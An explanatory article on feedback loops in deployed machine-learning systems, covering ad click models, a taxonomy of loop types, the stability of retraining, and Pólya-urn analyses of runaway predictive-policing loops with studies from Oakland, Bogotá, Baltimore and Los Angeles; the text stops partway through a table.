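# Degenerate and runaway feedback loops in deployed machine learning systems

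## How a deployed model comes to be trained on its own effects

A feedback loop in machine learning is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data used to train or update it. Lenders, hospitals, police departments and online platforms use models that learn from past cases to predict something about new ones. They usually retrain these models from time to time, fitting a new version on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. The earlier version's predictions have shaped that data. A video that a platform recommended has more views than it would otherwise have had, and an applicant whom a bank turned down has no repayment history there. Most predictions about people have this problem because somebody acts on them, while weather forecasting largely avoids it because a forecast does not change the weather.

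Whether a loop does harm depends on what the predictions affect and how strongly. Some loops leave the model better than they found it.

### One turn of the loop

Search advertising is a convenient example because the operator can log nearly every step. When someone types a query into Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a model estimates the probability that this user will click on each eligible ad. The ad system then roughly multiplies each estimate by the advertiser's bid, gives the best positions to the ads with the highest results, and drops ads that fall below a minimum. It records which ads it showed and which ones the user clicked, and engineers later train the next click model on that record.

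Suppose the first model estimates a useful ad's click probability at half its true value. The ad falls below the minimum for display, so the system stops showing it. The log then records neither clicks nor non-clicks for that ad, and the next model has no new data to correct the estimate. An overestimate tends to be corrected because the system shows the ad, users ignore it, and the next model lowers the estimate. This imbalance arises when the system selects which ads to show, and a better learning algorithm trained on the same log would not remove it.

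*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes two further loops in the same system. Irrelevant ads teach users to ignore ads or to search elsewhere, and advertisers adjust their bids to the returns they see. Economists had a theory of the advertisers' loop and statisticians had one of the training loop, but neither theory covered a working system in which all these loops run together. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, and improving either changes how users click on both. Two investment firms' trading models can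 form a hidden loop without anyone at either firm knowing. The textbook remedy for direct loops is exploration, which means deliberately making some decisions the model does not favour to learn what happens. Sculley and colleagues noted that the standard exploration algorithms do not necessarily scale to the number of choices a real system faces, and suggested adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. They also warned that loops are harder to notice when they work slowly, as they may when a team updates its model infrequently.

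### The assumption that fails

In batch training, engineers collect a fixed set of examples and choose the model with the lowest average error on it. (The feedback loop can also arise in online training, which adjusts the model as each example arrives.) The average is a good guide to future error only if the examples are independent of one another, and they and future cases all come from the same probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

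Fitting a model and scoring cases do not break this assumption by themselves, but it breaks when someone acts on the scores and the action changes what happens or what anyone records. After that, the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on such effects, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write this distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. A model trained on the initial distribution D may be the best one available for D and still do badly on D(θ). The examples are also no longer independent, because last month's examples were used to train the model that affects this month's.

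A feedback loop forms when a model's decisions affect the data it is later trained on. If a platform recorded the same cases and outcomes whatever its model decided, retraining would change the model but would not create a loop.

Engineers often adopt the assumption anyway, because statistical methods are of little use without repeated trials. Bottou and colleagues called their version the isolation assumption and treated each results page as a separate trial, with users and advertisers arriving from an unknown but fixed distribution. They knew this was true only up to a point, so they recommended also measuring stand-ins for user and advertiser satisfaction, such as human ratings of ad relevance, because a system can raise this month's revenue in ways that drive both groups away.

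### Two kinds of shift, and two sources

Covariate shift is a change in which cases or people appear in the data, while the link between a case's features and its outcome stays the same. Concept shift is a change in that link. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate both from hospitals. A model that sorts incoming patients by urgency may alter who comes to the hospital and when, but a given set of symptoms still points to the same illnesses; that is covariate shift. A model that predicts readmission may prompt staff to give high-risk patients extra care after discharge. If the care works, patients with the same records now return less often than before, and the old relation between record and readmission no longer holds. That is concept shift. (The similar phrase "concept drift" is looser, and many writers use it for any change in the data over time.)

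Either kind of shift can also come from outside the model. An ageing population changes a hospital's mix of patients, and a new drug can make an old diagnosis less dangerous. Retraining handles such changes tolerably well if it keeps pace, because the new model doesn't affect how fast the population ages. But a shift caused by the model changes in response to retraining. Once the readmission model learns that its high-risk patients seldom come back, it may stop flagging them, and they may then lose the extra care and be readmitted more often again.

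Records alone are seldom enough to identify which source is at work. On Bing, the ordinary rise and fall of clicks over a day was much larger than the difference between two versions of the ad system. Closer inspection of the logs can mislead too. Bottou and colleagues compared two random groups of 2,000 results pages, one where the model had estimated a low click probability for the top ad and one where it had estimated a high one. Users clicked the second ad on 6.2% of pages in the first group and 7.5% in the second, as if a strong top ad helped the ad below it. When the researchers split the pages by the model's estimate for the second ad, the pattern reversed. Between the first group and the second, the click rate fell from 5.1% to 4.8% where that estimate was low, and from 18.1% to 15.6% where it was high. The most likely explanation is that people who search with a purchase in mind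 click more on every ad and also push up every estimate. Even the reversed figures are inconclusive, because some other unrecorded cause could reverse them again.

A randomised experiment isolates the model's effect better. If the operator assigns users to two versions at random, outside changes affect both groups alike, so the remaining difference is due to the model. But the experiments on Bing took a couple of months each and covered only part of the loop. Advertisers can't be divided as easily as users, because several of them compete in every auction.

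### Five places where a decision can re-enter

A deployed model can change the data through several mechanisms. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates them by following one person through the decision process. The person comes from a population and has real characteristics, such as the ability to repay a loan. The decision-maker sees only measured features, such as a credit score, and sometimes a later outcome, such as repayment. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can then feed back into the process at five points.

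| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so its later training data comes mostly from native speakers. |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news feed shifts a reader's political opinions. |
| Feature | The measurements that stand in for those characteristics | A borrower repays an approved loan and the credit score goes up. |
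| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A bank charges a risky applicant more interest, and the extra cost makes default more likely. |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns how well candidates perform only if it hires them. |

The fifth loop filters the evidence about people without changing the people themselves. When only accepted cases reveal their outcomes, this problem is known as selective labels. The outcome loop can be much more serious than the banking example suggests. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a thesis that reprints the classification, adds the example of patients whom a model wrongly predicts will die. Doctors give them palliative care instead of treatment that might have saved them, and their deaths are then recorded as correct predictions.

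Several loops usually run at once, and lending can involve all five. They are also hard to tell apart in practice. A student who learns that a college weighs test scores may become better prepared, which changes the student, or may only become better at the test, which changes a feature. The college sees a higher score in both cases. Pagan and colleagues concede that much of the research they reviewed, 24 papers in all, does not distinguish between the two.

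To compare the loops, they simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend a single item to each of 1,000 users in two groups. A simple statistical model predicted each user's interest from past clicks, and the platform recommended the item when the prediction exceeded 0.5. The model was retrained after every round. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the individual version, receiving a recommendation raised a user's interest and not receiving one lowered it, so users became either very interested or indifferent. In the outcome version, the platform's decision made a click 20% more or less likely, and predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interest on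 a scale from 0 to 1, too high for one group and too low for the other.

The other two versions eventually corrected their initial errors. In the feature version, both groups had equal interest on average, but the platform's initial measurements understated one group's by 0.2. New clicks removed the error within 50,000 steps. The model version began with an untrained predictor. It soon became accurate for the more interested group but took far longer for the other, whose members seldom got the recommendation that would have produced data about them. It became accurate for that group only because measurement noise, acting as accidental exploration, occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold.

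These runs show what each mechanism can do, but not how often it does so. The researchers chose the rules, and in the individual version they came close to assuming the polarisation that followed by having recommendations reinforce interest. The starting conditions also differed between versions, so the effect sizes can't be used to rank the loops by danger.

### Loops that settle and loops that do not

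Engineers call a feedback loop reinforcing if it amplifies a disturbance and balancing if it dampens one. The older labels, positive and negative, confuse many readers, who take them to mean good and bad. Recommendation loops tend to be reinforcing, since users click on what the platform ranks highly. Traffic prediction loops tend to be balancing. If a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same back road, the road jams, and the app then predicts slower travel on it.

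Neither label reveals whether the loop settles. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case. Let the average outcome be a fixed part s, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the current prediction. Retraining to minimise squared error, with no other adjustment, then gives

next prediction = s + β × current prediction.

Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds half a minute because the platform displays the video more prominently. Starting from 10, the predictions rise to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and settle at 20. If each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes instead, they rise to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing. Balancing loops can also either settle or diverge. Suppose a road has a 10-minute delay when nobody issues a forecast, and each predicted minute of delay deters enough drivers to remove half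 a minute. The forecasts swing above and below 6.7 and settle near it. If each predicted minute removes 1.2 minutes instead, a forecast of 5 is followed by 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, and the swings keep widening. Unless they start exactly at the balance point, predictions in this model settle only when β is between −1 and 1. Real systems have limits that the equation lacks, so a reinforcing loop may stop at a ceiling, such as the number of hours in a day.

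A loop can settle on a forecast that is accurate but doesn't reflect a video's merits. The platform's forecast of 20 minutes matches how long people watch, but it is twice as long as they would watch on the video's merits alone. If β is the same for every video, the ranking stays the same and the distortion may matter little, but if some videos gain more from promotion than others, the ranking can change too.

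A degenerate loop drives exposure or a user's interests ever further from where they began. The term comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, who measured the distance between a user's current and initial interests. They called the process weakly degenerate if that distance eventually exceeds any given bound, even if the user sometimes drifts back, and strongly degenerate if it grows without limit and stays large. Even a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly at every moment could push them outward by always serving the current favourites.

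In a runaway loop, small or chance differences grow until the system's estimates no longer match reality. The standard example is the allocation of police patrols, where officers discover crime in the places the software sends them.

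## Why patrol allocation can run away: an urn model

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol next. Those records include both incidents that the public reported and incidents that officers discovered because they were present. A burglary victim will usually call the police regardless of where officers patrol, but officers can discover a drug deal only on a street they visit.

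*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the loop between patrols and discovered incidents that is simple enough to analyse by hand. In it, a district with slightly more crime than its neighbour eventually gets every patrol. This can take an extremely long time when the difference in crime is small, unless the software discards old data.

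### PredPol's aftershock model

The best-known product came from PredPol, an American company later called Geolitica. Its method comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while. Similarly, burglars often return to a street soon after a first success.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software divides the map into boxes 150 metres square. For each box it estimates the rate of crime at time t as

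λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers every earlier crime in the box and tᵢ is the time of crime i. The first term, μ, is a constant background rate, which is high if the box had many crimes over the past 365 days. The second term is the aftershock effect. Each crime raises the rate by θω at once, and ω determines how quickly the increase fades. On average a crime directly triggers θ further crimes. If θ were 0.2, 100 background crimes would lead to 20 more, those 20 to another 4, and so on, for about 125 in total.

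Crime records do not show which crimes are aftershocks, so the software starts with guessed parameters and calculates, for each crime, the probability that it was a background crime and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. It then re-estimates the parameters, using those probabilities as fractional counts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In Los Angeles, the software did this at 4 a.m. every day, ranked the boxes, and displayed the top 20 on a map for officers to patrol.

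The analogy with earthquakes fails because crime is measured differently. Seismologists have "seismographs everywhere", as a remark repeated in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) puts it, but police departments have nothing comparable. When an officer discovers a crime and it enters the record, both terms of the formula rise for the officer's box, while the same crime in a box without a patrol raises neither.

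### Two districts, two colours of ball

Ensign and colleagues modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls. In the model, a city has two districts, A and B, and one patrol. The urn starts with m balls for A and n balls for B, which represent past crime records. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send the patrol to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. The patrol discovers a crime with probability a if it is in A and b if it is in B. If it discovers one, the police add another ball of that district's colour. Otherwise the urn stays the same, even if a crime occurred in the other district.

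When the two crime rates are equal, this model is the Pólya urn. Days without a discovery only slow the process down. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagion (Renlund 2010, *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*). Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery is in A, the chance of patrolling A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second is also in A, the chance rises to 3/4.

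When crime rates are equal, district B's share of patrols settles at a random value between 0 and 1, so neither district takes everything. This happens because the probability of a sequence of discoveries depends only on the number in each district, not their order. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, the sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence A, B, A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that such a sequence behaves exactly like repeated tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random before the first toss. District B's share settles at that bias. If the urn starts with n balls for B and m for A, the bias follows a Beta distribution with density proportional to x^(n−1)(1−x)^(m−1), as Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

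With one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely. This leaves a 20% chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime. More starting data reduces the role of luck but also preserves the initial split. If the urn starts with 60 balls for B and 40 for A, B's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the 60:40 split came from uneven patrols in the past, nothing in the process tends to correct it.

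*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) applies a Pólya urn to courts that score the same people repeatedly. In its simulations, risk carries over from one decision to the next in ways that a one-time test of a scoring system does not capture.

### When one district has slightly more crime

Now let the patrol discover a crime on 10% of its days in A and 11% of its days in B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. Write x for B's current share of the balls and N for the total number. On any given day, the police add a ball for B with probability 0.11x, which raises B's share by (1 − x)/(N + 1). They add a ball for A with probability 0.10(1 − x), which lowers B's share by x/(N + 1). The average change in B's share is therefore

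[0.11x(1 − x) − 0.10(1 − x)x]/(N + 1) = 0.01x(1 − x)/(N + 1).

This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so there is no balance point at 52.4% or anywhere else in that range. Renlund proved that the share in such an urn always settles at a value where the average change is zero, and never at one from which the average change pushes it away. Here the average change is zero only at 0 and 1, and it pushes the share upwards just above 0, so B's share must tend to 1. The same argument works for any difference in crime rates, however small.

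The number of new balls for B depends on B's crime rate multiplied by B's share of patrols. Earlier discoveries raised that share, so it already reflects the crime rate, and each update counts the same difference in crime rates again.

Renlund's theorem covers urns in which drawing a given colour always adds the same number of balls, but a patrol sometimes finds nothing. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) proves convergence for a wider class of urns that allows random additions.

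### How long the runaway takes

Ensign and colleagues' theorem describes the model's behavior in the limit. The speeds below come from a separate calculation on the same model, not from their paper.

On average, B's count grows by a fraction 0.11/N a day and A's by 0.10/N, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's balls to A's rises by about 0.01/N a day, or (b − a)/N in general. The rise slows as the urn fills, because each new ball changes the proportions less.

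If the police never remove a ball, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1, a relation that Pemantle gives for urns of this type. For B's share to rise from 50% to 90%, A's count must multiply by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, and the whole urn by about 17 billion. Starting from 20 balls, with a discovery every nine or ten days, that would take almost nine billion years. Over any period that matters to a police department, the starting balls and early luck would determine the split almost as if the crime rates were equal. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20%, the same urn would need to grow only 45-fold, which would take about 13 years.

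Forgetting old data speeds up the runaway. In their runs with data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues removed 1% of the balls each day. Removing the same fraction of each colour leaves the ratio unchanged but keeps the urn small. With rates of 10% and 11%, the urn levels off at 10 or 11 balls, where removals match additions. The logarithm of the ratio then rises by about 0.001 a day, so the move from 50:50 to 90:10 takes about six and a half years. The daily rise is roughly the fraction of data forgotten each day multiplied by the relative difference in crime rates.

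Old crime data slows the runaway feedback, but engineers have good reasons to discard it, since a street that was dangerous five years ago may be quiet now.

Chance also has much more influence when the urn holds only ten balls. By a standard approximation, district A, which has less crime, has roughly a one in four chance of ending up with nearly all the patrols. Busier districts would put more balls in the urn, which would reduce the influence of chance.

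### Adding crimes that the public reports

Reported incidents arrive from both districts every day, wherever the patrol is. Suppose that people report crimes in each district in proportion to its crime rate, and that each reported incident adds r balls to the urn and each discovered incident adds d. If B's share of patrols is x, B gains b(r + dx) balls a day on average and A gains a(r + d(1 − x)). The share stops moving when the new balls arrive in the same ratio as the balls already in the urn:

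x/(1 − x) = (b/a) × (r + dx)/(r + d(1 − x)).

If d is zero, the right-hand side is b/a, and patrols match crime. If r is zero and the crime rates differ, the only solutions are x = 0 and x = 1, which is the runaway again. With both kinds of incident, exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1, and Renlund's theorem ensures that the urn settles there.

Ensign and colleagues took two Oakland districts with crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82, using data from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The rates affect the limit only through their ratio, 1.31, but the limit also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the equation becomes 0.31x² + 2x − 1.31 = 0, which gives a limit of 59.9%, compared with the busier district's true 56.7% share of crime.

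| Weight of a discovered incident, relative to a reported one | Long-run share of patrols in the busier district |
|---|---|
| 0 (reported incidents only) | 56.7% |
| 1 | 59.9% |
| 3 | 65.7% |
| 9 | 77.6% |
| Discovered incidents only | 100% |

Including reported incidents therefore prevents the runaway, but the model still exaggerates the difference in crime rates by a fixed amount. When the two crime rates are close and reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the model's estimate of the logarithm of the ratio between the rates is about 1.5 times the true value. The number of reports affects the result in the same way as their weight. If the public reported only a third as many crimes as a full-time patrol would discover, the effect would be the same as giving discovered incidents three times the weight.

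The type of crime therefore makes a large difference. The Los Angeles trials used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims often report to the police. People who take part in a drug sale rarely report it, so software that learns from drug arrests is much closer to the bottom row of the table.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' repair filters the data that goes into the software and leaves the software unchanged. When a patrol discovers a crime, the police discard the incident with a probability equal to the chance that they would patrol that district that day. If that chance was 80%, they keep one discovery in five on average.

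Suppose the patrol has an 80% chance of going to B each day and a 20% chance of going to A, and the crime rates are 11% in B and 10% in A. Over 100 days, it makes on average 8.8 discoveries in B and 2 in A, so B appears to have more than four times as much crime. The police keep 20% of the discoveries in B, or 1.76, and 80% of those in A, or 1.6. Their ratio is 1.1, which matches the ratio of the true crime rates.

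This works for any split of patrols. B gains x × b × (1 − x) balls a day on average, and A gains (1 − x) × a × x. Both gains contain the factor x(1 − x), so the new balls arrive in the ratio b to a, and B's share settles at b/(a + b). In the Oakland example, that share is 56.7%, even without any reported incidents.

The repair is a form of importance weighting, which means counting each observation in inverse proportion to the chance that it was collected. Survey statisticians call the weighted total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. A survey that contacts one in ten city households and one in two rural households counts each city answer ten times and each rural answer twice. For the patrols, the police would divide the 8.8 discoveries in B by 0.8 and the 2 in A by 0.2, which gives 11 and 10. Discarding incidents gives the same ratio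 on average and keeps the input as an ordinary list of crimes, which existing software can read, but in the example it discards more than two-thirds of the discoveries.

The discard rule in this simple form is exact only for two districts. If three districts had crime rates in the ratio 3:2:1, the rule would lead to patrol shares of 60%, 40% and zero. Dividing by the patrol probability gives the right ratio for any number of districts.

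Ensign and colleagues also tried the repair on PredPol's algorithm. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, with the algorithm learning from the previous 180 days of incidents. Runaway feedback occurred when the algorithm learned from unfiltered discoveries but not when they were filtered. A 180-day window discards old data about as fast as the urn that loses 1% of its balls a day. If incidents arrive steadily, the average one in the window is 90 days old, compared with about 100 days for a ball in the urn.

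Ranking can make the loop worse than in the urn model, because PredPol selects the top boxes instead of drawing places at random. Suppose the police always send the patrol to the district with more records, learn only from discoveries, and never delete records. If A starts one record ahead, the patrol goes to A every day and B never gains a record, even if B has ten times as much crime. Importance weighting cannot fix this, because B has no chance of a patrol and so produces no discoveries to weight. The police would first have to send some patrols to B and record the probability of sending them there.

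### How the assumptions affect the result

The model treats the chance of discovering a crime as a measure of how much crime there is, but discoveries also depend on what officers look for and how many people they stop. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that arrests are a poor stand-in for offending, especially for offences found through stop and search. The repair corrects for how often police visit a district but not for what they do there. If two districts have equal crime but officers search twice as many people in B, and so make twice as many discoveries per visit, the repaired urn will settle at 67% for B.

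Reports can also be misleading. People who distrust the police may call them less often, and a visible patrol may encourage or discourage calls. If reporting rates differ between districts, even an urn that uses only reported incidents will settle at the wrong share.

The urn model also assumes that crime rates are fixed, but they change over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found that bias between racial groups grew in most scenarios unless a change in the data moved the police focus to other neighbourhoods.

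Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that patrols deter nothing. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols following PredPol's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4% on average, an effect that the aftershock formula leaves out. Deterrence works against the runaway, because a heavily patrolled district then yields fewer discoveries per visit. Suppose crime in a district falls in proportion to its share of patrols, and the rates without any patrols would be 10% in A and 11% in B. A short calculation shows that B still ends up with everything if a full-time patrol prevents less than about 9% of crime. If it prevents 20%, the urn settles with 71% of patrols in B. (These percentages are not directly comparable with the 7.4%, which Mohler and colleagues estimated across whole police divisions with only part-time patrols in the boxes.)

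Deterrence is less reassuring if it moves crime elsewhere. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that targeting may reduce crime where police concentrate and increase it where they do not. A department that learns mainly from crime its own officers discover would see the decrease but could easily miss the increase.

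Finally, the model treats patrols in proportion to crime as the correct outcome, but whether that is correct depends on what the patrols are for. In *Decision making with limited feedback*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) instead aimed to minimize the number of uncaught crimes. They assumed that each officer can catch one crime in each period. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the police send one officer to the first, three to the second and none to the third. The officers catch two crimes and miss five, and two officers are idle. However the police divide the officers, the number of missed crimes exceeds the number of idle officers by three, because there are seven crimes and four officers. The police can therefore minimize missed crimes, which they cannot count directly, by minimizing the number of idle officers.

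This let the researchers use a standard learning algorithm that explores as it learns. Over T periods, its total shortfall against the best fixed allocation grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average shortfall per period shrinks towards zero. If the public reported every crime, exploration would be unnecessary and the guarantee would depend less on the number of officers.

With a single patrol and crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the fixed allocation that discovers the most crime is to send the patrol to B every day. The runaway urn ends up with this allocation unless chance locks it on to A, although its ball counts would still be useless as estimates of crime. The case for proportional patrols rests instead on the burden that policing places on residents. Sending every patrol to B would expose its residents to all the stops and arrests, even though their district has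 only a tenth more crime than A. Proportional patrols would share that burden almost equally, and over 100 days they would discover 10.5 crimes on average instead of 11.

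## What simulations and field trials of predictive policing show

Ensign and colleagues proved that patrols can enter a runaway feedback loop in an urn model with two districts. For this to happen in a city, officers have to go where the software sends them, their presence has to change the crime records, and the changed records have to alter the next forecast. Researchers can test the last condition by running the published algorithm on real crime records, but they need field studies to learn whether officers follow the forecasts and how their patrols affect the records.

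### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which used drug-crime records from the police in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police data with an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. Most crimes have no such estimate at the neighbourhood level, but people report their own drug use in a large national health survey. The researchers combined the survey answers with a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents who match the city's demographics, and estimated how many drug users lived in each small square of the map.

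By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly, with more users where more people lived. In the police records, however, two largely non-white and low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each grid square. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

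That run contains no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not change the records. The software passed on a bias already in them. In a second experiment, the researchers introduced feedback by adding 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged square that day and using the enlarged record in the next forecasts. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares, relative to the rest of the city, then became higher than in the original run.

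The 20% was an assumption, and it limits how far the loop can go. Because the extra crimes are a fixed fraction of those already in the data, a square that the algorithm flags every day ends up with at most 1.2 times its original record. The experiment shows patrols reinforcing an existing pattern, but it could not have reproduced the urn's outcome, in which discoveries in one district stop entirely.

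PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crime. Lum answered for both researchers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They had chosen drug crime because it was the only kind they could check against an independent survey, and they expected the same problem with any records that cover some places better than others. Lum added that the second experiment does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Critics had also objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum responded that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing.

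The company's reply described what it advised customers to do more accurately than what they did. The Markup, an American news organisation that obtained millions of PredPol's forecasts, reported in 2021 that the software had made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. The company's chief executive said that it told police departments to leave such offences out, but that the departments made their own decisions. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), cites an earlier email in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the software could predict.

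The objection is stronger, though, where departments took the advice. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of crime reports come from victims and witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. In the urn model, patrols discovered a third of all incidents, and giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight exaggerated a small difference in crime rates by about half. If patrols discovered only 6%, the exaggeration would shrink to about 6%.

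### When victims do not call the police

Relying on victims' reports weakens the loop but introduces a different error, because victims in some places call the police much more often than in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), using survey data from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% in the district of Usaquén to 33% in Antonio Nariño and Usme. At those rates, if all three districts had the same number of crimes, the police would hear of about 2.5 times as many in Antonio Nariño or Usme as in Usaquén.

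The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, removed the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model much like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots. Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims in the city, but the model predicted only a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims report crimes, it predicted 26% too many. On average, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average of past crimes made similar mistakes, so the data caused the errors, not PredPol's formula.

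Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right figure, but the model still often chose the wrong squares. Within a district, chance strongly affects which squares' crimes reach the police, and scaling up every square by the same factor also scales up those chance differences. A full correction would need a separate survey in each of several hundred squares. Police records alone cannot fill the gap. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method that flags areas whose records are unusual compared with those of similar areas, but it cannot estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

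Reporting is not always lowest in poor or minority neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which 44% of assaults where both people were Black came to police attention, compared with 25–33% for other combinations. A model trained on victims' reports may therefore send too many or too few patrols to a minority neighbourhood.

Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols, so their model has a biased input but no feedback loop. A loop could still form if police presence changes how often people call. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts, which would make the loop slightly reinforcing. He also cites a Milwaukee study in which residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named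 Frank Jude. In that case, aggressive policing reduced the reports that a forecast would use.

### PredPol against older methods in Baltimore

Police departments mapped crime long before they bought forecasting software. In hot-spot policing, analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the places with the most. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* uses records from Baltimore to test whether the forecasting program PredPol is any worse than this. The study represents hot-spot policing with two versions of a standard density map, which spreads each past crime over the surrounding area. One version uses the last month of crime, and the other, like PredPol, uses about a year.

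The simulation runs for 300 days from 1 January 2019 and treats the recorded crimes as all the crime that occurred. Each day the algorithm places 40 or 400 officers, depending on the setting. One officer has a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the neighbourhood, two officers have a 75% chance, and so on. In half the settings, residents also have a 40% chance of reporting each crime. Only crimes that are detected or reported enter the data for the next day. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations of staffing, reporting and crime type (all crimes or aggravated assault alone) 20 times.

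On average over the 300 days, police detected the most crime under PredPol in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also treated Black and White neighbourhoods most equally in five settings when measured by their shares of the police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But its results worsened over time. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the one-year map. On three of the four measures of bias, the change was fastest under PredPol in most settings. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings.

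The slow drift of the one-year map fits the urn model, in which older data slows runaway feedback. PredPol had the same year of records but gives more weight to recent crimes, so old records lose influence faster. Three hundred days is too short to tell whether its early advantage would last.

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol used as input. It shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. In the latter case, the mostly White neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton were among those that most often received more than their share of officers. These shifts also explain some of the apparent improvements in the simulation. As officers moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, the gap between the groups narrowed, but in a longer run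 it might have widened again in the opposite direction.

The simulation leaves out deterrence and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, although rates differed widely in Bogotá. It also treats police records as the true level of crime, which may matter more. If officers in the past recorded a larger share of the crime in Black neighbourhoods, extra patrols there would look proportionate in the simulation.

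### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrest data from the field trials of PredPol in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol whenever they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from the division's own crime analyst, and the officers did not know which had produced it. The comparison covers 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days.

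| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in boxes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
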